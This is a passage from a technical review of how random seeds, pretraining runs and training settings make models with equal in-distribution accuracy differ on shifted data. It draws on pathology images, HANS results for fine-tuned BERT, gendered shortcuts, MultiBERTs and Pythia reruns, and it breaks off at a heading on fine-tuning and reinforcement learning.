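Miller and colleagues' accuracy plot includes different convolutional networks and random-feature models, all trained from scratch. Comparing it with a plot that averages ten runs of each model gives a rough estimate of how much of the scatter comes from random seeds.

If a share s of the scatter's variance comes from independent seed effects, averaging ten runs divides that part by ten and reduces the scatter's variance to 1 − 0.9s of its original value. The ratio of the scatter's variance to the variance explained by the line is (1 − R²)/R². For single runs, R² was 0.40, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If half the scatter's variance came from seeds, averaging would reduce the ratio to about 0.83 and raise R² to 0.55. If all of it did, R² would rise to 0.87. R² after averaging was 0.39, so the estimated share from seeds is zero.

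Miller and colleagues also conclude that training randomness cannot account for the variability. The estimate of zero is too low to take literally, given the spread that Koh and colleagues measured. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy range from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. If they were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 13 points. Differences between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.9 to 6.4 points, would then account for between a seventh and a quarter of the variance, and averaging would raise R² only to between 0.43 and 0.46. Sampling error could plausibly hide such a small rise. On either calculation, most of the scatter comes from differences between recipes.

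R² depends heavily on when training stops. The R² of 0.39 comes from models trained to convergence. When Miller and colleagues stopped each run at its best accuracy on the in-distribution validation set and then averaged ten runs, R² rose to 0.77. Stopping by accuracy at the fourth hospital gave only 0.46. They leave the reason open. Long training may lead architectures to use stain and texture differently, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this.

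Miller and colleagues also tried ImageNet pretraining and *colour jitter*, a data augmentation that randomly changes the colours of training images to imitate differences between hospitals. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for their results.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs | Estimated share of scatter from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 | About 0 |
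| ImageNet pretraining | 0.05 | 0.14 | About 75% |
| Colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 | About 90% |

These shares are rough because they assume that averaging changes only the scatter around the line. The estimate for pretraining is especially weak, because small sampling errors in an R² near zero change it completely. The result for colour jitter is more informative. Jitter raised average accuracy at the new hospital and greatly reduced the scatter, and averaging over seeds then removed most of the remaining scatter. Once training deals with the main difference between hospitals, the choice of architecture seems to matter much less, and the random seed accounts for most of the remaining variation.

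Runs still varied widely with jitter. All the jittered models had fairly high in-distribution accuracy, so Miller and colleagues don't know whether the close relation would hold for weaker models. Jitter works here because researchers already knew that colour was the problem, and it doesn't protect against differences between hospitals that nobody has thought to imitate.

The ImageNet result is a reason not to assume that pretraining makes runs agree, though ImageNet contains everyday photographs. These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and their figures shouldn't be applied to pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue slides. Such a model may already have learned to handle many stains. But developers who fine-tune the same released model share its pretraining seed, so repeating the fine-tuning can't show how much a different pretraining run would change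 the results.

### Retinal cameras and skin types

D'Amour and colleagues found smaller but similar effects in two other kinds of medical image. Ten runs of their eye-disease classifier varied more on retinal photographs from an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). However, the new camera supplied only 287 photographs, far fewer than the standard set contains, and a smaller test set adds noise to the comparison. A fairer test would repeatedly draw 287 photographs from the standard set and measure the variation between runs on each sample. If the runs still varied more on the new camera's photographs, sample size could not be the reason.

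D'Amour and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for their skin-condition classifier, by shuffling the skin-type labels. The skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its colour and its response to sunlight. The ten runs differed in the random initial weights of the layers added for fine-tuning. The last column of the table below gives the largest standard deviation that independent errors could cause, which occurs at 50% accuracy.

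| Skin type | Images | p-value | Maximum test-set noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | 4.8 |

Only type IV stands out. If the four tests were independent and chance were the only cause, at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time.

Difficulty could also produce a low p-value. If type IV images are harder than average, and more of them are images that about half the runs get right, accuracy would vary more between runs on them than on a random group of the same size, even if the runs' errors were independent. Shuffling the labels doesn't account for this, but a permutation test that reassigns each image's correct answers among the runs would.

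Runs can still differ when the p-value is high. If some runs are better than others on all skin types, that difference is present in the random groups as well as the real ones, so the test can't detect it. The result for type II therefore gives no sign that runs differ more on this skin type than on the others, but they may still differ on it.

A developer who checks only one run for unequal accuracy across skin types might wrongly attribute the result to the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues point out that, on this test set, some of the ten runs would appear to have larger disparities than others even though the training procedure was identical. Test-set noise could produce much of that difference for type V, which has only 109 images. A larger sample would reduce the noise, and testing several runs would show whether the disparity comes from the training procedure or is specific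 to one network.

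## Fine-tuned BERT models on the HANS test of reading shortcuts

The ten Camelyon17 runs that tied at the training hospitals had a standard deviation in accuracy of about 5 points at the new hospital. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a wider spread on a language task in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times. The runs had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence in the HANS test had a standard deviation of 17 points.

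The task was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The right label is *entailment* if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, *contradiction* if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and *neutral* otherwise.

The training data come from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Williams, Nangia and Bowman showed paid workers a sentence from an existing text and asked for three new sentences, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The 392,702 training pairs cover five genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. In-distribution accuracy here means accuracy on 9,815 other pairs from the same genres.

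### Three shortcuts

When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that contradict it. A model could get all 261 wrong and lose only 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for negation and otherwise keep predicting entailment from word overlap.

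Their test set, HANS, targets this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | Assumption | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
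| Constituent | The premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. For each shortcut, five templates produce pairs that the shortcut labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels wrongly. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so predictions of neutral or contradiction count as non-entailment.

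A model that follows the shortcuts predicts entailment for every pair, so it scores near 100% on the half of HANS where the shortcuts work, near zero on the half where they fail and 50% overall. Random guessing between the two labels would also give 50% overall, so accuracy where the shortcuts fail is more informative. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS and 95 online workers averaged 76%. The workers were about equally accurate on both halves, so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

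### A hundred runs of one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen started all 100 runs from the same pretrained BERT-base weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. After three passes through the data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI.

On the half of HANS where the shortcuts give the right answer, every run scored at least 93% for each shortcut. On the other half, accuracy for lexical overlap ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. For the subsequence and constituent shortcuts, the means were 5% and 13%, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points.

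Test-set noise can't explain the spread in accuracy on the lexical-overlap cases. With 5,000 pairs, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, which would account for less than half a percent of the observed variance. Differences in MNLI accuracy explain almost none of the spread either. MNLI accuracy had a range of 1.2 points across 100 runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. On the probit scale, that is 0.01, compared with about 0.36 for the lexical-overlap cases. Even if the line relating lexical-overlap accuracy to MNLI accuracy had a slope of 5 on that scale, MNLI differences would account for only about 2% of the variance.

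The next table breaks the results down by grammatical construction. In every example, the correct label is non-entailment.

| Construction | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor saw the lawyer → The lawyer saw the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor saw the doctor → The doctor saw the actor | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
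| Relative clause | The actor called the banker who the judge saw → The banker called the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctor saw the judge and the actor → The judge saw the actor | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The doctor was helped by the judge → The doctor helped the judge | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | Unless the judge slept, the actor ran → The judge slept | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
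| Clauses joined by "or" | The judge resigned, or the actor ran → The actor ran | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |

Under the same training recipe, how a run handles swapped subjects and objects depends largely on the seed, but every run handles passives wrongly. Every run predicted entailment for at least 96% of the passive pairs in the table, and for at least 99% of the passive pairs where entailment was correct. So even the runs that did best on swaps had not learned a general rule about who does what to whom.

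A model can be accurate on MNLI without failing on passives, even though the uniform failure looks structural. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the extra pairs. BERT can therefore handle these constructions without losing accuracy on MNLI, but none of the 100 ordinary fine-tuning runs produced such a model. Trying more seeds may help with swaps, but passives require a different training method.

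The 100 runs, which used the same kind of training with different seeds, averaged 19% on swapped subjects and objects, and some scored more than 60%. The original HANS experiment used one BERT run, which scored 0% on these cases. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen discussed that result as a failing of BERT trained on MNLI, but the 100 runs show that the score varies with the seed.

### Shared errors and the overall score

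Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the variation between runs comes from independent errors on single examples. The table gives their results for ten BERT-base runs, with the standard deviations converted into shares of variance. EQUATE tests reasoning about quantities, using some sentences from real texts and others generated by rules.

| Test set | Total standard deviation (points) | Part from independent errors (points) | Independent errors' share of variance |
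|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, training genres | 0.24 | 0.18 | 56% |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.20 | 0.18 | 81% |
| EQUATE, real sentences | 0.66 | 0.59 | 80% |
| EQUATE, generated sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 | 0.8% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 0.4% |

Errors shared between examples account for more than 99% of the variance on HANS and 44% on MNLI. On MNLI, the standard deviation from independent errors is 0.18, three quarters of the total of 0.24, so independent errors account for the other 56% of the variance. The 44% is uncertain, because with ten runs, independent errors alone would produce a total at least as large as the one on MNLI about 7% of the time.

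The 100-run study offers a rough check on the MNLI figure. On average, two of its runs chose the same label for 93.1% of examples, so one was right and the other wrong on at most 6.9%. The average variance of a single example is therefore at most half of that, which limits the contribution of independent errors to 0.19 points. This is close to the 0.18 that Zhou and colleagues found, although they trained on MNLI and SNLI together.

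Zhou and colleagues' total standard deviation of 1.51 points on HANS looks small beside the 12 points for lexical overlap because overall accuracy averages six equal categories. A category with a standard deviation of 12 points can contribute only 2 points to the overall figure. The shortcuts work in three of the other categories, where accuracy is nearly always close to 100%. The 100 runs would have an overall standard deviation of about 2.1 points if the six categories varied independently, or about 3 if the three difficult ones rose and fell together. The 95% interval around Zhou and colleagues' estimate, roughly 1.0 to 2.8 points, overlaps with this range.

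*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on detecting shortcuts in text classifiers, shows the same dilution. For ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base, it reports a standard deviation of 1.65 points on HANS as a whole and 9.78 points on the lexical-overlap cases where the shortcut fails. Those cases make up a sixth of HANS, so they would contribute 1.63 points on their own and could account for almost all the overall variation. The paper's training method, which reduces reliance on detected shortcuts, raised average accuracy on these cases from 9.5% to 54.3%, but its three runs still differed widely, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

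Two runs can also have the same overall HANS score but different accuracy on each half of the test. A run that predicts non-entailment more often gains accuracy on the half where the shortcuts fail, but may lose some on the half where they work.

### Similar templates or different solutions

Zhou and colleagues explain the variation on HANS differently from McCoy, Min and Linzen. They emphasise the test set, in which many near-identical sentences come from the same template. When they plotted the correlations between predictions on different HANS examples during training, the strong correlations formed blocks that matched the templates. MNLI examples showed no such blocks.

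McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. If many of these fit MNLI equally well, small differences in the starting weights or the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. To reduce differences between runs, they propose either models with stronger built-in preferences for some solutions over others or training data that cover more grammatical constructions.

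The two explanations are partly compatible. Under both, the runs behave differently on HANS and researchers should test several of them. Zhou and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to the models, which don't learn these constructions reliably, and they too recommend stronger built-in preferences. The explanations differ on how far the results extend beyond HANS. A run that is good at HANS's swapped sentences should keep its advantage on swapped sentences with other wording if the runs have learned different rules, but it may have no advantage there if template similarity is the main cause.

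The published standard deviations provide some evidence that accuracy on different templates rises and falls together across runs. Accuracy varies widely between runs on four of the five lexical-overlap templates in the table. The average over all five would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points if accuracy on each template varied independently, and 13 points if the templates were perfectly correlated. The actual figure is 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between templates. Similarity between examples within a single template can't explain this correlation. Runs that do well on swaps also tend to do well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions.

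A higher score on HANS does not show that a run handles grammar better. The templates share a small vocabulary, and some runs may just be more likely to predict non-entailment when a hypothesis repeats the premise's words. The pair of examples with the highest covariance in Zhou and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence against this explanation. The two examples come from different templates and have opposite labels, which seems inconsistent with such a simple tendency, but HANS contains about 450 million pairs of examples, and with ten runs some of them would match perfectly by chance.

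Their comparison of generated and real sentences in EQUATE supports the template explanation, because shared errors account for far more of the variance on the generated sentences. But the two sets also differ in content and difficulty, so template similarity may not be the only reason.

A better test would keep the constructions and change the wording. Researchers could write dozens of new templates for each construction with fresh vocabulary, or collect real sentences that contain it, and include pairs with both labels. They wouldn't need to train new models, because McCoy, Min and Linzen released the weights of all 100. They would mainly need to measure the average covariance between examples from different templates, as with patches from different tissue slides. A value near zero would support the template explanation, while a large positive value would show that runs differ in something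 more general. Comparing how well each run separates entailment from non-entailment pairs would then show whether some runs handle grammar better or just predict non-entailment more readily.

Even a clear result would not show that the runs occupy separate minima, because that requires measuring the loss at points between their weights as well as comparing their answers.

HANS seems to measure something beyond its own templates. After training on HANS-like examples, BERT also improved on a separate set of comparisons, such as between a cat and a dog, that used different grammar and vocabulary. It improved a lot on short sentences and modestly on long ones. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen withheld some constructions from the added data, BERT did well on certain ones but scored 0% on passive pairs whose correct label was entailment. The added data still included passive pairs with the opposite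 label, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

### Size, architecture and training software

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of several sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, one from the Hugging Face library and one they wrote themselves. The table gives mean overall accuracy on HANS, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

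| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hugging Face program | Their own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50.0% (0.0) | 50.0% (0.02) |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 51.0% (0.3) | 52.0% (0.4) |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0% (0.8) | 69% (4) |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0% (2.0) | 77.8% (2.4) |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1% (1.1) | 77.7% (1.7) |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0% (0.6) | 82.1% (1.0) |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6% (0.8) | 69.2% (2.2) |

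Adding parameters doesn't help the smallest models. BERT-medium has almost ten times as many parameters as BERT-tiny but still scores close to 50%. Above that size, larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa do better. ALBERT-base, whose layers share their weights, does much better than BERT-medium with about a quarter of the parameters, so size isn't the only factor. RoBERTa-base is nearly the same size as BERT-base and has the same basic design, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text.

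Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, also found that larger models rely less on lexical overlap, in paraphrase detection and reading comprehension as well as in inference. They trace this difference to the pretrained models. Whatever its seed, a fine-tuning run therefore starts from a network that already makes the shortcut more or less likely.

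The small models' scores vary little between runs because every run fails in the same way, predicting entailment for nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues found the same with ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, which averaged 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Runs begin to differ once some of them rely less on the shortcuts. It is less clear whether their scores converge again as models improve. With Bhargava and colleagues' own program, the standard deviation was 4 points over 16 runs of BERT-base and 1.7 points over ten runs of RoBERTa-base, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two largest models had only three runs each, so their figures are too uncertain to extend the comparison.

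For BERT-base, the choice of training program mattered more than the choice of seed. Bhargava and colleagues raised its average on HANS from 54% to 69% without changing the architecture, while its MNLI accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%. They trained for four epochs with their own program and suspect that batch size contributed to its greater variation between runs. Two papers that fine-tune BERT-base on MNLI may therefore use different training settings, and details that seem minor can shift the HANS average by 15 points. This matters when comparing published HANS results for BERT-base, which Bhargava and colleagues found to range from 50.0% to 62.5%.

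Bhargava and colleagues cite a plausible explanation for the effect of longer training. Tu and colleagues (2020) found that the few MNLI examples that contradict the shortcuts take longer to learn, and that longer fine-tuning doesn't help if those examples are removed. The two-weight model behaved the same way when 1% of its examples separated the two inputs.

Several other changes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Processing the premise and hypothesis separately left accuracy close to 50%, as did a method meant to subtract superficial features from BERT's output. Training small modules inside a frozen network came closer.

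### Recent language models

Recent HANS results for fine-tuned BERT-base are no better than earlier ones. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), the models averaged 52% accuracy on HANS over ten seeds, with 84% on MNLI. They predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples.

Large general-purpose models do better. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, with plain instructions and no fine-tuning. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI, and they cite an earlier result of 75% on HANS for ChatGPT-3.5. Small recent models can still score near chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

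A model can score higher on HANS without reading better. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model predict non-entailment more often, which happens to help on HANS.

Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026. Such scores would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. Studies of related weaknesses suggest that large models still use superficial cues. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were usually more accurate on sentence pairs with more similar wording, although the less similar pairs were paraphrases and may have been harder for other reasons. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026),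 DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance performance on MNLI after the nouns were deleted, and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. Some of those pairs may still be solvable from the remaining words, so the figures don't measure shortcut use directly.

All these scores for large models come from a single released version of each. Testing with different prompts would measure sensitivity to prompts, but only retraining the model could show whether another run would follow the same shortcuts.

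## Pretraining seeds and larger language models

The 100 BERT runs that differed so widely on HANS shared one set of pretrained weights, so their spread came from fine-tuning alone. D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining as well, with a nested design. They pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds, and then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each task. If pretraining matters, the five groups of 20 should differ by more than fine-tuning alone would cause. The F statistic makes this comparison:

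F = 20 × (variance of the five group averages) / (average variance within a group).

An average of 20 runs has a twentieth of the variance of a single run, so F would be close to 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. Otherwise, F is roughly 1 + 20 × (pretraining variance / fine-tuning variance), so (F − 1)/20 estimates that ratio.

### Gendered shortcuts

Two of the tasks test whether a model relies on stereotypes about occupations. In the first, the model rates how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues compared its rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A model that ignores gender would have a correlation near zero.

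The second task is pronoun resolution, in which the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The grammar of each test sentence determines the answer, but a model can also guess from the pronoun's gender and the occupation mentioned.

Across the 100 runs, the correlation with occupation statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 for pronoun resolution. Performance on the ordinary test data varied much less: correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 for sentence similarity, and accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5% for pronoun resolution.

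Accuracy was only weakly related to how much a run relied on gender. The rank correlation between test performance and gender correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.40) and 0.08 for pronoun resolution (−0.13 to 0.28). These intervals are probably too narrow if they treat the 100 runs as independent, because each group of 20 shares a pretrained model. Runs with weak gender correlations were still about as accurate as the others, so accuracy on these tasks doesn't require relying on gender.

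The last column of the next table gives the estimated share of variance that comes from pretraining, calculated from F. The spelling and number tests come from a set of natural language inference sentence pairs designed to be difficult.

| Measure | F | Share of variance from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, test score | 5.66 | 19% |
| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
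| Pronoun resolution, test accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun resolution, gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |
| MNLI, training genres | 1.71 | 3% |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Spelling errors, training genres | 25.11 | 55% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% |

Pretraining and fine-tuning both contribute to the variation, and fine-tuning seems to contribute more on HANS and the gender correlations. But five pretraining runs give only a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for pretraining's share of the variation on HANS runs from about 3% to 67%.

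F is a ratio, so it can be large even when the runs differ little. Pretraining accounts for about half the variance on MNLI's other genres, yet all 100 runs scored between 83.8% and 84.7% there. On HANS, F is much smaller but the spread is far larger. Accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on MNLI's training genres. It was also nearly unrelated to accuracy on the other difficult tests, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.2. As with the ImageNet runs, high accuracy on one kind of shift rarely predicted high accuracy on another.

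D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to equally sensible alternatives. Their overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, design and training data. Scores for single categories, such as religion, varied more than overall scores, but smaller categories also have more test-set noise, which D'Amour and colleagues did not remove here.

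### Twenty-five pretraining runs

*The MultiBERTs* provides 25 pretraining runs of the smaller BERT-base, with five fine-tuning runs of each on MNLI. On the HANS cases where the shortcuts fail, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Two fine-tuned models disagreed on 6.4% of MNLI examples if they shared a pretraining seed and on 9.9% if they did not. On the difficult HANS cases, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. Using different pretraining seeds therefore increased disagreement by about 55% on both datasets, although the gap in percentage points, which the paper emphasises, is wider on HANS. Runs differ more on HANS, but these figures are not evidence that pretraining accounts for a larger share of the difference there.

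The pretraining seed mattered more in a test of gendered shortcuts in pronoun resolution. Correlations with occupation statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. Averages of five runs had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that pretraining caused at least about two thirds of the variance between single runs. One likely reason is that these experiments froze the pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on top, so later training could do little to change what the network had learned.

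### What the Multi-Bootstrap can support

The paper's statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty of an average over pretraining runs. Each round draws 25 pretraining seeds with replacement from the original 25, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It separately draws a new test set with replacement from the original examples, then scores every drawn model on every drawn example. If a pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages their scores instead of drawing among them. The variation in the result over 1,000 rounds is the estimate of uncertainty.

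The way seeds are drawn depends on the comparison. When a researcher modifies each of the 25 models, each original is paired with its modified version, and each round uses the same seeds for both. In one such comparison, further training on text with swapped gender pronouns reduced the average correlation with occupation statistics from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). When two sets of models come from separate pretraining runs, the models can't be paired, so each round draws seeds for each set independently. If the baseline is one released model, such as the original BERT, the result applies only to that model, not to the procedure that produced it.

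An unpaired comparison in the paper shows the risk of leaving out a source of uncertainty. The average correlation was 0.192 when pretraining used the altered text from the start and 0.256 when the altered text came only at the end.

| What each round redraws | p-value | What a significant result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds | 0.005 | The first procedure has a lower average on these 60 occupations |
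| Occupations | 0.053 | These particular models have a lower average on other occupations |
| Both | 0.132 | The first procedure has a lower average on other occupations |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would report a clear improvement, but the evidence is too weak to show that it extends beyond the 60 occupations tested.

The Multi-Bootstrap gives an interval around the average over runs and doesn't measure how widely runs differ. With enough seeds, this interval becomes narrow even if individual runs remain far apart. A developer who will deploy only one model also needs to know the spread between runs.

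### When fine-tuning can't make up for pretraining

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much stronger effect of pretraining in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small transformers (the type of network used in modern language models) on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw coordinates and could learn the geography only from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the shifted test mixed the two groups.

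The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but shifted accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on the shifted test. In-distribution accuracy was not exactly equal across runs after fine-tuning, and its correlation of 0.51 with shifted accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the pretraining seed, because the seven models cover the whole range of results. A random draw of seven would include one of the three best models only about 7% of the time.

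Another experiment gives better evidence that pretraining caused the differences. Yang and Park trained two weak models to reproduce a strong model's internal activations, which raised their accuracy on shifted data to 28% and 27%. When the weak models were instead trained to imitate the strong model's predictions, their accuracy stayed at about 7%. The strong model's advantage therefore came from how it represented the cities internally, and ordinary fine-tuning did not give it to the weak models.

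### Whether the spread shrinks with size

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They have ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each question had four equally common answers, that would mean two runs giving the same answer about 62% of the time.

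Two of the ten largest models did worse than the rest. Their training loss had jumped sharply, so a developer could have noticed the problem without any shifted data. They are examples of unstable training, not of runs that perform equally well in distribution but differently on shifted data.

Gender-bias scores also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. That may be right for these benchmarks, but the 25 BERT models differed in bias by more than later training could explain. Applying Jordan's estimator to the ten runs' answers would help settle whether the differences between them are real.

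*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the predicted next-word probabilities were across five seeds at each Pythia size. Early in training, the runs became less alike even as all of them improved. Larger models later grew more alike, while the smallest did not. But for rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had been before training. Larger size therefore seems to make runs agree on common text, though these tests used text similar to the training data. The agreement may not extend to shifted data with more rare words.

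Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models to combine two facts about invented people, then tested them on people whose facts the models had learned only separately. Accuracy on these questions varied more across pretraining seeds at the larger model size. It ranged from 21% to 32% across ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The range is also wider on the probit scale, so the higher average accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The two unstable pretraining runs at 410 million may account for some of it.

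Above this size, researchers have repeated pretraining only a few times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their average task scores ranged from 54.0% to 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. An extra stage of training changed the grammar score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public.

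### Gradual odds and sudden abilities

As models get larger, the spread between runs can grow before it shrinks if a larger model is more likely to learn a skill but not certain to. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, accuracy was *bimodal*, meaning that most runs scored either high or low.

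Suppose, for simplicity, that every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 10%. If a share p of runs succeeds, the average score is 10 + 80p, and the standard deviation is 80 · √(p(1 − p)).

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 24 | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 37 | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 40 | 10% or 90% |
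| 4 | 70% | 66% | 37 | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 24 | 90% |

The average score rises steadily, but no single run scores near 50%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 10% to 90%, and would then probably conclude that the skill appears suddenly at a certain size. Another researcher using different seeds could see the jump at a different size, or see the score rise and fall several times.

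Earlier critics had argued that many sudden abilities are an artefact of strict scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked this by using a continuous measure of error instead, and the runs still fell into two groups. Some changes were gradual, but in the addition task successful runs first appeared abruptly once the model had three layers, or two attention heads (units that look up relevant earlier text) per layer.

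Their experiment on English grammar is closer to HANS. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models followed a rule more consistently. The extra layers still increased the difference between runs, because the seed affected which rule a model followed.

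Zhao and colleagues also worked with Qwen2.5, a family of larger language models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups by score, while every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above chance. The low-scoring group mostly failed to answer in the required format, so much of the difference in scores came from format rather than knowledge. Runs of the same size shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

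### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

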